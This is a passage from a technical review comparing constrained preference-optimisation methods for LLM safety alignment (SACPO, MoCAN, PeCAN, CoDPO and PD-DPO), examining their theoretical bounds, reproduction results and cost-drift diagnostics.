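where M is the average, over the reference model's answers, of the squared ratio π/π₀. In the two-answer example M is 1.64, so the violation is at most 1.6ε. If the trained model nearly always gives an answer that had a 1% probability under the reference model, the factor is about 8. If that answer had a probability of one in a million, as a 20-token refusal might, the factor is about 700. The bound is therefore weakest where training has to change the model most.

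A similar bound limits the loss of reward, but only if the truly best model still meets the safety limit when scored by the learned cost model. Wei and colleagues object that this condition is hard to verify, and the example supports them. The best model there is exactly 0.8 points safer than the reference model. If the learned cost of the unsafe answer were 0.95 instead of 1, the same model would appear only 0.78 points safer and would fail. Overestimating the cost would do no harm. The proof uses this condition only for the reward bound, so the safety bound holds without it.

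SACPO's bounds assume that reward and safety are linear functions of a shared set of features, and that some model meets the limit with room to spare. Both bounds contain an exponential factor whose exponent includes

(2/β) × B × (error in λ)

where B caps the size of the scores. With B = 1, a multiplier that is 20% too low raises this factor to 1.9 when β is 1 and to about 11 when β is 0.1. Beaver costs often reach 20 in size. With B = 20 and β = 0.1, an error of only 0.1 in λ gives a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷, and the bound says nothing useful.

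SACPO's results depend on the gap between the chosen multiplier and the best one. Wei and colleagues criticise this dependence because the gap "can be unbounded", which slightly overstates the problem. Wachi and colleagues prove that the best multiplier lies below a finite ceiling and consider only choices in that range. The ceiling is about 2.1 in the two-answer example, but a developer cannot calculate it in advance because it depends on how well the best model performs. Wei and colleagues derive bounds for their own method that don't depend on the gap or require the condition on the cost model.

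SACPO's bounds have two further weaknesses. The safety bound applies only if the finished model meets the limit according to the learned scores, so it assumes that a developer has already caught any serious error in λ. The reward bound stays above zero even when the scores and the multiplier are exactly right. With B = 1, it allows a loss of 0.32 in the two-answer example, where the true loss is zero.

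Neither paper's bounds cover a neural network that stops short of the ideal solution. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, mainly object to MoCAN and PeCAN because the multiplier is right only for a model that a real network may be unable to reach. But they show why Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid repeated updates. In a simple example, updating the model and the multiplier together makes both circle the solution and drift outwards. Their averages over training can still converge, but developers normally deploy the last model. Li and colleagues keep the repeated updates and add a prediction of the next step to damp the circling.

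### The original results

Huang and colleagues trained MoCAN and PeCAN from Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They used version 1.0 of the Beaver reward and cost models to label MoCAN's data and score its answers. The table compares the safety improvement they predicted before training with the one they measured afterwards, in points of average cost.

| λ | Predicted improvement | Measured improvement (95% interval) |
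|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, one of them at its edge, and in the other two the model was slightly safer than predicted. This is good evidence that a developer can predict the effect of λ without training. It is weaker evidence that training reached the theoretical optimum, because with β at 0.1 the prediction is close to the score of the best of 128 answers.

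In GPT-4 Turbo's comparisons of the trained models with Alpaca-7B, MoCAN had the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety of all the methods tested, including Safe RLHF and DPO. Each MoCAN model took about 15 hours on a single 48 GB chip. Huang and colleagues claim a saving of at least 25% over earlier constrained methods, but they had to guess the running time of Safe RLHF.

Wachi and colleagues also started from Alpaca-7B and asked GPT-4 to compare each model with it. They used 129 ordinary prompts to test helpfulness and 83 dangerous prompts to test safety, because GPT-4 had overrated the helpfulness of safe models when both tests used dangerous prompts. SACPO beat Safe RLHF on both criteria when the safety stage used DPO. It did much worse when the safety stage used KTO, and Wachi and colleagues could not explain why.

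In theory, the order of the two stages makes no difference. In the experiment, training for safety first usually gave comparable results, but the results differed clearly at some settings, especially at β/λ = 0.01. P-SACPO did better than averaging a helpfulness-only model with a safety-only one. SACPO's results seem to depend on the starting model, since in Peng and colleagues' tests it improved the safety of Alpaca-7B far more than that of Llama-3.2-3B.

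### Kim and colleagues' rerun

Kim and colleagues retrained MoCAN and PeCAN with the official code and with multipliers from the original paper. They scored the results with the unified Beaver models, on the same scale as their SafeDPO tests.

| Method | λ | Harmless ratio | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeCAN | 3.2 | 90.6% | 0.6 |
| PeCAN | 1.0 | 87.9% | 0.9 |
| PeCAN | 0.15 | 48.4% | 5.4 |
| MoCAN | 2.0 | 49.8% | 6.0 |
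| MoCAN | 0.9 | 45.1% | 6.0 |
| MoCAN | 0.5 | 40.1% | 6.5 |
| MoCAN | 0.1 | 40.5% | 6.0 |

PeCAN became safe only by losing nearly all its gain in helpfulness. In Kim and colleagues' tests, SACPO had almost the same harmless ratio (89.6%) and a helpfulness score of 2.8, and SafeDPO did better on both measures. MoCAN gave unsafe answers at least half the time at every multiplier, which is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where it was the best method.

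This is partly because Huang and colleagues reported average improvements and win rates but not the share of safe answers. Peng and colleagues scored Alpaca-7B with the same version 1.0 judges and found an average cost of 6.24, with 44.0% safe answers. If Huang and colleagues started from a similar model, even their safest MoCAN model had an average cost of about +1. A straight line between Peng and colleagues' results for Alpaca-7B before and after SACPO gives a rough conversion from average cost to the share of safe answers.

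| λ | Measured improvement, midpoint | Harmless ratio, estimated from the original | Harmless ratio, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.2 | 41% | 40.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 48% | 40.1% |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 54% | 45.1% |
| 2.0 | 5.2 | 57% | 49.8% |

On this estimate, the rerun was up to 9 percentage points less safe than the original, a much smaller gap than the headline results suggest. The conversion is rough, but it makes it less likely that the rerun failed completely.

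The win rates fit this reading too, since an answer can be safer than Alpaca-7B's without being safe. When a user asked how to write a phishing email, Alpaca-7B gave instructions. The MoCAN model with λ = 2 replied that this cannot be done legally, but then described what makes such emails convincing. A judge should prefer the MoCAN answer to Alpaca-7B's but might still rate it unsafe.

The change of judge probably explains some of the remaining difference. Huang and colleagues scored MoCAN with the same models that had labelled its training data, so any mistakes MoCAN learned from those models would have counted as improvements. But the judge seems to affect average scores more than harmless ratios. In Kim and colleagues' tests of Safe RLHF, switching the judge from version 1.0 to the unified model cut the average safety score from 11.8 to about 2.7 but barely changed the harmless ratio.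 A different judge alone is therefore unlikely to make a safe MoCAN model appear to fail half the time.

The same change may have helped PeCAN, because its safety labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF's human annotators and the unified cost model was also trained on that dataset. MoCAN's labels come from the older Beaver models.

The two methods' multipliers are also on different scales, because λ multiplies a Beaver cost in MoCAN and a log-ratio from a DPO model in PeCAN. PeCAN at λ = 0.15 and MoCAN at λ = 2.0 scored about the same on both measures, so the rerun may have tested mostly the helpful end of MoCAN's range and the safe end of PeCAN's. As λ grows, MoCAN's labels approach a pure safety ranking. Kim and colleagues' DPO model trained on such a ranking, without a margin, reached 76.8%, so a higher multiplier would probably have made MoCAN safer. The choice of β may also matter, since a smaller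 value lets the model move further from Alpaca-7B. Huang and colleagues ran PeCAN with β at both 0.025 and 0.1, and Kim and colleagues do not say which they used.

Kim and colleagues used the official code unchanged, which was reasonable, but they were testing competitors to their own method and report no repeat runs. They also took λ from a list instead of running the search that is MoCAN's main contribution. Going by Peng and colleagues' figure, getting the average cost below zero would have required an improvement of about 6.2 points over Alpaca-7B. Huang and colleagues' highest predicted improvement was 5.39, at λ = 2.0, so for that limit the search would have either chosen a multiplier larger than any in the rerun or found none large enough.

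## CoDPO gives less weight to pairs that favour the costlier answer

The methods so far assume that the preference data need correcting. In November 2026, Liu and Yan proposed CoDPO (conflict-aware DPO), which checks this before training by comparing the costs of the winners and losers in a dataset. If the winners have higher costs overall, CoDPO gives less weight to the pairs responsible. The comparison correctly predicted whether plain DPO would raise the measured cost on all six datasets they tried. But CoDPO only reduces the rise, so it does not enforce a safety limit. Its test also indicates that PKU-SafeRLHF needs no correction, which conflicts with what Kim and colleagues found.

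### Pressure and repair

A conflict pair is a preference pair whose winner has a higher cost than its loser, meaning that it scores worse on a separate criterion such as safety, length or correctness. Liu and Yan call all other pairs, including ties, matching pairs. DPO favours the winner in both kinds, so it moves the model towards the costlier answer in a conflict pair and the less costly one in a matching pair. If the conflict pairs outweigh the matching pairs, the model's average cost rises, which Liu and Yan call constraint drift.

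Their first theorem covers a single training step. A pair's effect on the average cost is the product of three factors:

- how strongly DPO still pushes on the pair
- the difference in cost between its two answers
- how much learning the pair changes the cost of the model's answers in general, per unit of that difference

The pressure on cost is the sum of these effects over the conflict pairs, and the repair is their sum over the matching pairs. If the pressure exceeds the repair, a small enough step raises the expected cost. A second theorem covers training that gives conflict pairs less weight. Once their average weight falls below the repair divided by the pressure, a small enough step no longer raises the expected cost.

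Computing the third factor requires the model's gradients, so Liu and Yan simplify. At the start of training every log-ratio gap is zero and DPO pushes equally on all pairs. They also assume that conflict pairs and matching pairs have about the same general effect per unit of cost difference. Only the cost differences then remain:

diagnostic = total cost reduction over matching pairs / total cost increase over conflict pairs

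If the diagnostic is 1 or more, plain DPO should not raise cost. If it is below 1, intervention is needed, and its value is the average weight that conflict pairs should get. The diagnostic is below 1 exactly when winners have a higher average cost than losers, so a developer can compute it from the scored pairs without using the model.

The simplifications hold only roughly. DPO's pushes become unequal as training proceeds, and when Liu and Yan recalculated the ratio during a run of plain DPO, it fell from 0.71 to 0.60. The assumption of similar general effects is harder to check, and it matters most for safety. Learning to comply with one dangerous request might spread to other requests more easily than learning to refuse one. The theorem also requires the third factor to be positive, which means that learning to prefer a costlier answer never makes the model safer, and learning to prefer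 a less costly one never makes it less safe. Razin and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on this, because training on pairs in which both answers were refusals made their models refuse less.

### An example with 60% conflict pairs

Suppose a dataset has 60 conflict pairs and 40 matching pairs. If the two answers in a pair differ in cost by 10 on average in both groups, the diagnostic is 400/600, or 0.67. If the average difference is 20 in the matching pairs and still 10 in the conflict pairs, the diagnostic is 800/600, or 1.33, and plain DPO should not raise cost even though most pairs are conflicts.

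In the first case, CoDPO has to bring the average weight of the conflict pairs down to 0.67. It leaves matching pairs at 1 and gives each conflict pair the weight

w = exp(−(d/τ)^p)

Here d is how much worse the winner scores than the loser. CoDPO solves for the value of τ that produces the required average. The exponent p, which Liu and Yan set to 8, controls how sharply the weight falls as conflicts become more severe. The table assumes that d equals the difference in cost, which is 5 for half the conflict pairs and 15 for the other half.

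| Weighting | Weight at a difference of 5 | Weight at a difference of 15 | Weighted cost increase | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 | 1 | 600 | 400 |
| p = 1 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 358 | 400 |
| p = 8 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 300 | 400 |

Both versions have the same average weight, but p = 8 applies almost all of the weight reduction to pairs with severe conflicts, so it removes more of the pressure towards costlier answers. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers rated for helpfulness, raising p increased the reduction in drift from 22% to 75% with almost no effect on how well the model learned the preferences.

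CoDPO is designed only to keep cost from rising, as the two-answer example from earlier sections shows. With β = 1, 73% of labels favour the unsafe answer, so the diagnostic is 27/73, or 0.37. Giving those labels a weight of 0.37 exactly balances the labels for the two answers, and the ideal model gives the unsafe answer 50% of the time, as the reference model does. Plain DPO would raise this to 73%, and SafeDPO's swap would lower it to zero.

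### Weights from text-to-video training

The weights come from PSDPO (physical and semantic DPO), which Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed for text-to-video models in *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints*. In PSDPO, the preference label marks which of two videos better obeys the laws of physics, and the separate criterion is how well each video matches the text. In one pair, the text asked for a slice of lemon, but the winning video showed a whole lemon sinking convincingly among rising bubbles. About 51.5% of their 10,000 pairs had a conflict of this kind.

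PSDPO uses the formula above with p = 1 and τ = 0.02, a value chosen by hand. A pair whose winner matches the text worse than its loser by 0.02 gets a weight of 0.37, and one with a gap of 0.05 gets 0.08. Meng and colleagues also left out all conflict pairs for the first 1,000 of 3,000 training steps. They prove an upper limit on how far the conflict pairs can push the model, and this delay reduces the limit by a third, though that does not guarantee that the model drifts less.

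The CoDPO experiments provide little evidence that the weights help. On VBench, a video benchmark, the score for matching the text was 77.01 under plain DPO, 77.08 with the weights, and 78.25 with both the weights and the delay. A milder weighting, with τ at 0.10, scored 73.61. A very large τ gives plain DPO, so a mild weighting should not do much worse than both plain DPO and a strong weighting. Noise between runs may therefore be larger than the effect of the weights. On a second benchmark, VideoPhy-2, all three weightings slightly improved the match to the text.

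Meng and colleagues keep the conflict pairs because the physics labels in them are still correct and useful. That argument is weaker for safety. The label in a conflict pair may correctly identify the more helpful answer, but training on it with DPO makes an unsafe answer more likely, and a smaller weight only slows this down.

### A shift that grows during training

CoDPO sets its weights once, so they cannot respond if cost keeps rising. Liu and Yan therefore add a term to the loss:

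−w × log σ( gap + β × s × (c_w − c_l) )

Here gap is the log-ratio gap, c_w and c_l are the costs of the winner and loser, and s is the strength of the shift. In a conflict pair the added term is positive, so DPO gives the pair less weight, as if the model had already partly learned it. In a matching pair the term is negative, so DPO gives the pair more weight.

SafeDPO's margin has the same form, with safety labels in place of costs, but SafeDPO swaps preference labels first, while CoDPO keeps the original ones. In the ideal solution, β × s acts as the multiplier λ, so the training target is reward minus βs times cost. As with *BSO*, this holds only if the preference labels disagree or the network generalises as if they did.

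Liu and Yan cap s at the strength that would cancel the first-order drift without any weights:

cap = 2 × average of (c_w − c_l) / (β × average of (c_w − c_l)²)

In the example with 60% conflict pairs, if every matching pair differs by 10 and β is 0.1, the cap is 4/11.5, or 0.35. At that strength, DPO's initial push on the severe conflict pairs falls from 0.5 to 0.37, and its push on the matching pairs rises to 0.59.

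Training starts with s at a tenth of the cap. Every 500 steps, CoDPO measures the average cost on the stored pairs and raises s by another tenth of the cap if the cost has risen since the last check. On a small dataset, s may rarely increase. With batches of 16, for instance, one pass over HelpSteer2's 7,220 pairs takes about 450 steps, so training could end before the first check.

The rule resembles explicit dual optimisation, but it compares the cost with the previous measurement rather than with a limit. If the model became much less safe between two checks and then stayed at that level, s would rise once and then stop rising, no matter how far the cost exceeded what the developer could accept.

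### The diagnostic on six datasets

Liu and Yan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with average conflict weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, then measured how the model divided its probability between the two answers in each training pair. The preferred answer's average share shows how well the model learned the preferences. The expected cost is the average of the two answers' costs, weighted by their shares, and drift is the change in expected cost from the starting model.

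| Dataset | Preferred answer | Cost | Conflict pairs | Diagnostic | Weight at which drift is zero | Drift under plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | More helpful | Length | 57% | 0.71 | 0.76 | +20 characters |
| GSM8K | More detailed explanation | Wrong answer | 71% | 0.40 | 0.27 | +5.9 points |
| ARC | Higher reward-model score | Wrong answer | 58% | 0.72 | 0.61 | +1.9 points |
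| Math-Calc | More calculations | Wrong answer | 56% | 0.80 | 0.50 | +2.6 points |
| TL;DR | Preferred by people | Length | 58% | 0.59 | 0.43 | +1.0 character |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | More helpful | Safety score | 2.5% | 1 or more | None | −0.003 |

The diagnostic predicted the direction of drift every time, but its estimate of the weight at which drift disappears was off by 0.05 to 0.30. On four of the five datasets with upward drift, the estimate was too high, so using it as the weight would still let cost rise. Some of the drift is very small. The drift of 20 characters on HelpSteer2 adds 1.6% to an expected length of about 1,227 characters, and the drift of one character on TL;DR, a set of summaries, adds 0.8%.

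Getting the direction right is less impressive than it looks, because it follows almost automatically from how Liu and Yan measure cost. If training raises the winner's share by the same amount in every pair, the expected cost rises whenever winners cost more on average, which is the condition the diagnostic checks. Their theorems concern the answers a model would generate, but this test doesn't generate any. It also can't detect likelihood displacement, because the shares only measure how likely each answer is relative to the other in its pair.

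The shares may also depend heavily on length, because the formula as written compares the probabilities of whole answers, which usually fall with each added word. The starting model gave winners a 45.4% share on HelpSteer2, where the winner is the longer answer in 57% of pairs. A model that always favoured the shorter answer would give winners about 43%.

In repeats of the HelpSteer2 experiment with other starting models, the diagnostic did not predict the size of the drift. The diagnostic depends only on the data, so it was 0.71 each time, but plain DPO's drift ranged from +18 characters for a DeepSeek model to +92 for Mistral-7B. With the recommended weights, drift was −7 for the DeepSeek model and +45 for Mistral-7B. The weights also reduced drift when Liu and Yan replaced DPO with three other preference losses, though with IPO it went from +15 to −36.

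Dropping the conflict pairs kept cost down but retained only 7% to 41% of plain DPO's gain in the winner's share on HelpSteer2, GSM8K, ARC and Math-Calc. On TL;DR, the share fell below the starting model's. This measure penalises filtering because it still counts the conflict pairs. In 71% of the GSM8K pairs the "winner" is a wrong answer, so a model that learns to prefer correct answers scores badly. In safety data, part of the lost gain would be a preference for unsafe answers, which developers should want to remove.

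### Five other methods on the same data

Liu and Yan compared CoDPO with SafeDPO and four other methods. PD-DPO adjusts a multiplier during training according to a cost limit. C2-DPO constrains the training update itself. MODPO combines several objectives in one DPO-style loss, and Rewarded Soups averages the weights of models trained for different goals. For MODPO and Rewarded Soups, the table uses the setting with the least drift in either direction. Each cell gives the drift, followed by the winner's share. Drift is in characters for HelpSteer2 and in percentage points of wrong answers for the others.

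| Method | HelpSteer2 | GSM8K | ARC | Math-Calc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – / 45.4% | – / 35.1% | – / 43.9% | – / 42.0% |
| Plain DPO | +59 / 56.6% | +12.9 / 45.3% | +5.5 / 53.2% | +7.1 / 65.2% |
| SafeDPO | −132 / 43.7% | −35.3 / 28.4% | −49.3 / 41.2% | −35.2 / 44.2% |
| PD-DPO | −128 / 45.2% | −36.0 / 28.9% | −50.9 / 42.7% | −35.7 / 44.9% |
| C2-DPO | about 0 / 45.7% | +0.4 / 35.3% | +0.3 / 44.2% | about 0 / 42.3% |
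| MODPO | −74 / 50.2% | −18.0 / 36.5% | −15.8 / 46.6% | −17.5 / 51.4% |
| Rewarded Soups | +3 / 50.9% | +1.8 / 40.6% | −1.0 / 48.0% | +0.1 / 54.0% |
| CoDPO | +18.7 / 64.0% | +8.2 / 55.1% | +4.6 / 62.2% | +6.6 / 75.7% |

SafeDPO and PD-DPO reduced cost sharply and left the winner's share near or below its starting value. This happened with PD-DPO despite its explicit dual updates, which should in principle lower the multiplier once cost falls below the limit. Such a large drop in cost suggests that the limit was very strict or that the multiplier had not yet settled.

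On the three sets of questions with right and wrong answers, these low shares are very close to those of a model that always preferred the correct answer. Such a model would give the original winners a share of 29% on GSM8K, 42% on ARC and 44% on Math-Calc, because the rest of those winners are wrong. SafeDPO scored 28.4%, 41.2% and 44.2%, and its expected share of wrong answers on GSM8K fell from 36% to about 1%. On these figures, someone who wanted correct answers would choose SafeDPO or PD-DPO over CoDPO. Liu and Yan acknowledge that SafeDPO and PD-DPO aim to satisfy a constraint, whereas their comparison favours methods that learn preferences with limited drift.

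The HelpSteer2 results are better evidence of harm to the model. JudgeLM, a language model trained to compare answers, preferred CoDPO's new answers to SafeDPO's in 86.3% of cases and never preferred SafeDPO's. Against PD-DPO, CoDPO won 73.9% of comparisons and lost 3.0%. SafeDPO lost every comparison that wasn't a tie, which suggests more serious damage than the loss of completeness that may naturally come from training a model to favour shorter answers. *Suan* reports similar falls in quality under SafeDPO.

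The same judge found little benefit from CoDPO itself, rating 75.5% of its comparisons with plain DPO and 76.6% of those with C2-DPO as ties. CoDPO had raised the winner's share by almost 19 points from the starting model, while C2-DPO had barely changed it. The large gain on stored pairs therefore made little visible difference to the answers the model wrote.

Cost rose on all four datasets under CoDPO, but CoDPO reduced drift relative to plain DPO by 68% on HelpSteer2, 36% on GSM8K, 16% on ARC and 7% on Math-Calc. Most of the reduction on HelpSteer2 came from the weights, which lowered drift from +59 to +20. The shift lowered it further, to +18.7.

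### Two drift figures for plain DPO

Liu and Yan report a drift of +20 characters for plain DPO on HelpSteer2 in the experiment that varies the weights, but +59 in the comparison of methods. The second experiment also reports +20, but for the model with CoDPO's weights and no shift. Mixing up these two rows cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because plain DPO's figures on the other three datasets also differ between the two tables above.

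The winner's share under plain DPO is the same in both experiments to a tenth of a percentage point on all four datasets. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree so closely, so the models are probably the same and the cost calculation must differ. A different starting cost does not explain the difference. On GSM8K, the starting cost would have to be 29 points instead of 36 to turn +5.9 into +12.9. But PD-DPO lowered the cost by 36 points, which is impossible from 29 because the share of wrong answers cannot fall below zero.

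The smaller figure is more plausible on GSM8K. If training raises the winner's average share in both groups of pairs, the share of wrong answers cannot rise by more than the winner's overall share, which rose by 10.2 points. A drift of +12.9 would mean that plain DPO made correct winners less likely in the matching pairs, which is possible but would be surprising.

The difference between plain DPO's two sets of drift figures affects the main claim for CoDPO. CoDPO's drift is below the larger figures on every dataset, but above the smaller ones on GSM8K, ARC and Math-Calc. The comparison is fair only if drift was calculated the same way for both models. The difference also affects the test of the diagnostic. The weights the diagnostic recommends should have brought drift close to zero, but in the comparison of methods they left it at +10.5 points on GSM8K and +6.8 on Math-Calc.

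CoDPO's winner shares are 7 to 11 points above plain DPO's, although the first experiment suggests that giving conflict pairs less weight usually lowers the share. On GSM8K, nearly every pair seems to have one correct and one wrong answer, so the reported totals can be used to separate pairs with correct winners from pairs with wrong winners. The totals imply that the share of the wrong winners rose by about 20 points under CoDPO and 16 under plain DPO, even though CoDPO gave those pairs only 40% of the weight. A longer run or a higher learning rate for CoDPO would produce this pattern and make the comparison uneven.

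### Why findings on PKU-SafeRLHF conflict

PKU-SafeRLHF is the only safety dataset among the six, and Liu and Yan classify it as self-correcting, which means that plain DPO should not raise cost. In an experiment that differed from theirs in almost every respect, Kim and colleagues found that plain DPO on helpfulness labels from the 30K version made a model less safe. In their tests of the safety margin, plain DPO lowered the harmless ratio from the reference model's 45.5% to 38.6% with the unified Beaver judge, and from 45.3% to 36% with the version 1.0 judge.

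| | Liu and Yan | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 73,907 | About 27,000 |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alpaca-7B with supervised training on the dataset |
| Safety measure | Score from a reward model | Share of answers that a cost model judges safe |
| Answers measured | The two stored answers in each pair | New answers to 798 test prompts |
| Result of plain DPO | Cost fell by 0.003 | Harmless ratio fell by 6.9 points (unified judge) |

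PKU-SafeRLHF has had several releases. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes one with over 300,000 pairs, of which 51,166 were mixed. Ji and colleagues list about 164,000 entries in the version they last updated in October 2024. The rate of conflicts in one release may not apply to another.

Conflicts seem to be rare in the newer data. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) found 3,552 prompts out of about 90,000 (4%) for which the more helpful answer was not the safer one and the two answers differed in severity. That count uses the dataset's own labels, so Liu and Yan's low rate is not just a product of their reward model.

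Still, one would expect a detailed safety score to rank the less helpful answer as safer in more than 2.5% of pairs. The unified Beaver models agree with human rankings only 70% to 74% of the time, even on the qualities they were trained to judge. The much closer agreement here between a helpfulness label and a separate safety score suggests either many exact ties, which count as matching pairs, or labels and scores that are not independent. If most pairs are ties, the dataset contains little information about safety for DPO to learn and is not correcting itself.

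Pairs of two unsafe answers may explain more of the conflict. The filtering results in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* imply that GPT-4o-mini judged both answers unsafe in about 82% of 43,452 pairs. If the more helpful of two unsafe answers is also slightly less harmful, Liu and Yan's method counts the pair as repair. But DPO may learn from it to answer dangerous requests helpfully, and the model's new answers would then become less safe while the measured cost on stored pairs fell. SafeDPO drops all pairs of two unsafe answers. Kim and colleagues' filtered model was also trained without them, and without pairs that preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. It was about 12 percentage points safer than plain DPO.

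The starting models matter too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already gone through its developer's preference training, while more than half of the answers from Kim and colleagues' reference model were unsafe. Liu and Yan's model also had little chance to drift, because it barely learned the preferences in this dataset. Training raised the winner's share only from 39.6% to 41.7%.

Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model gives unsafe answers, which is what a developer needs to know. Liu and Yan's result does not contradict theirs, because it shows only that DPO did not favour the costlier of two stored answers. Training the same starting model with plain DPO on each release, then scoring new answers, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the data. Until then, a diagnostic above 1 is not a good reason to skip safety training.

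## What PD-DPO gains from explicit dual updates

Most of the methods so far fix the strength of the harm penalty before training, and CoDPO adjusts its correction without comparing cost to a limit. PD-DPO (primal-dual DPO) keeps explicit dual optimisation but replaces reinforcement learning with DPO-style losses. *Primal-Dual Direct Preference Optimization for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) introduced the method, and the 2026 paper by Wei and colleagues is the revised version. Unlike SafeDPO, PD-DPO has a bound on how far a model trained on finite data can exceed its cost limit. But the bound is far too loose to be informative for a language model, and most of the published results come from runs that never updated the multiplier.

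### A safety loss without a cost model

PD-DPO learns from two sets of preference pairs, one labelled for helpfulness and one for harm. Neither set ranks answers by reward minus λ times cost. C-DPO deals with this by scoring the answers and redrawing the labels, which takes a reward model and a cost model. Du and colleagues rearrange the closed-form solution instead. For a fixed λ it gives

r(y) − λc(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant

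The first stage of PD-DPO is ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels. It produces a helpful model, π_H, whose log-ratio supplies the reward:

r(y) = β log(π_H(y)/π₀(y)) + constant

Subtracting the first line from the second removes both the reward and the reference model:

λc(y) = β log(π_H(y)/π(y)) + constant

If the harm labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, their probabilities depend only on cost differences, so the constants cancel. For a safer answer s and a more harmful answer u, the loss in the second stage is

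−log σ( (β/λ) × [ log(π(s)/π_H(s)) − log(π(u)/π_H(u)) ] )

Both probabilities for each answer come from language models, so the developer does not have to train a cost model. For a fixed λ, PD-DPO's loss is the same as the loss in SACPO's second stage. The main difference is that PD-DPO can update λ after each round, using an estimate of the current model's average cost.

In the two-answer example with β = 1, a multiplier λ that is 20% too low gives 17% unsafe answers instead of 10%. Three exact dual updates with a step of 1 raise λ from 1.28 to 1.54 and reduce the unsafe share to 11%. SACPO would stay at 17% until the developer noticed the problem and trained again.

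### Measuring the current model's cost

In theory, the current model answers N prompts, and M people judge whether each answer is unsafe. PD-DPO assumes that each person calls an answer with cost c unsafe with probability σ(c), which is 73% for a cost of 1. If a share p of the people call an answer unsafe, its estimated cost is ln(p/(1 − p)). This is infinite when everyone agrees, so Wei and colleagues limit it to between −C and C, where C is the largest possible cost.

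Collecting human labels during training is expensive. Wei and colleagues therefore use a fixed set of 1,024 stored pairs with safety labels, and weight each answer by π(y)/π₀(y) to account for how much more or less likely the current model is to give it. An earlier version of the paper scored the model with the unified Beaver cost model, so PD-DPO still relied on a cost model, although it didn't train one.

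With one label per answer, each answer's estimated cost can only be C or −C, so the overall estimate depends on the weighted share of unsafe answers and not on how severe they are.

The weights are a bigger problem. If training makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the answer's weight is about 17,000. If training makes each token 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A few answers can therefore determine the whole estimate. The weights are also correct only if the stored answers came from the reference model, which is at best approximately true of a public dataset.

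The published settings appear to have a scale problem. The step size for λ matches the paper's formula if C is 0.25, but the cost limit is 1.2. If the weights average 1, as they should, the estimated cost cannot exceed 0.25, which is below the limit, so λ should only fall. In the experiment λ rose at first, so either large weights inflated the estimate or the limit uses a different scale.

### The bounds on lost reward and excess cost

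After K rounds, PD-DPO returns an equal mixture of the K models it has trained. Du and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

lost reward = O( λ₁C/√K + B )

excess cost = O( (C/(ρ√K)) × ((λ₁ − 2ρ)²/λ₁ + λ₁) + B/ρ )

Lost reward is how far the reward, including the KL penalty, falls below that of the best permitted model. Excess cost is how far the average cost exceeds the limit. λ₁ is the starting multiplier, and ρ is a known ceiling on the best multiplier. O notation omits constant factors, so the formulas give the rate at which the errors shrink but not their size.

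The terms with √K come from the search for λ, and four times as many rounds halve them. B adds up four errors caused by limited data:

- rating only N answers in each round, an error that shrinks as 1/√N
- asking only M people about each answer, which shrinks as 1/√M
- inferring costs from a limited number of harm labels
- inferring rewards from a limited number of helpfulness labels

The last two errors depend on data coverage, meaning how often the preference pairs include both the answers that the best permitted model would give and those given by each model trained along the way. If the trained models move towards an unsafe answer that appears in no pair, the bound stays large even if developers add more pairs about other answers. Developers cannot fully check coverage in advance because the trained models do not exist yet.

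In the earlier version's formula, these two errors never quite reach zero, even with unlimited data. Comparisons show the differences between scores but not their common level, and the formula includes uncertainty about that level. The revised online method avoids this problem by measuring each answer against a baseline policy.

High scores also make the bound much looser. The two coverage errors include a factor of about e^C for costs, and the revised online bound includes e^(2C). When two costs differ by 20, nearly every label favours the same answer, so the labels would look the same if the difference were 25. Beaver costs often reach 20, which makes even the smaller factor about 500 million.

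The bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible prompts and answers, because the analysis treats each answer as a separate entry in a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens, so no dataset could be large enough to make the bound small. Real networks generalise between similar answers, but the proof does not account for this. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is tabular.

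Even a tight bound would cover only the average cost, so it would not guarantee that any particular answer is safe. Du and colleagues leave limits on individual answers to future work. The bound also applies to the mixture, not to the last model trained. If half of the models give 5% unsafe answers and half give 15%, the mixture meets a limit of 10%, but the last model may not. Li and colleagues describe guarantees for the last model as an open question in this kind of training, and their own method addresses it.

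### Conditions compared with earlier methods

PD-DPO's proof requires bounded rewards and costs, preference labels for both that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and at least one model whose average cost is strictly below the limit. The developer must also know ρ, an upper bound on the optimal multiplier, and each training round must fully minimise the loss. The table follows Wei and colleagues' comparison of methods.

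| Method | Models to train | Conditions in the comparison | Bound for the returned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 3 | Bradley–Terry labels | No |
| C-DPO | 3 | Bradley–Terry labels; some model strictly below the limit | No |
| MoCAN, PeCAN | 3 | As for C-DPO; best model also passes under the learned cost | Yes |
| SACPO | 2 | As for C-DPO; best multiplier known | Yes |
| SafeDPO | 1 | Bradley–Terry labels; every prompt has a possible safe answer | No |
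| PD-DPO | 2 | As for C-DPO | Yes |
| PD-IPO | 2 | Some model strictly below the limit | Yes |

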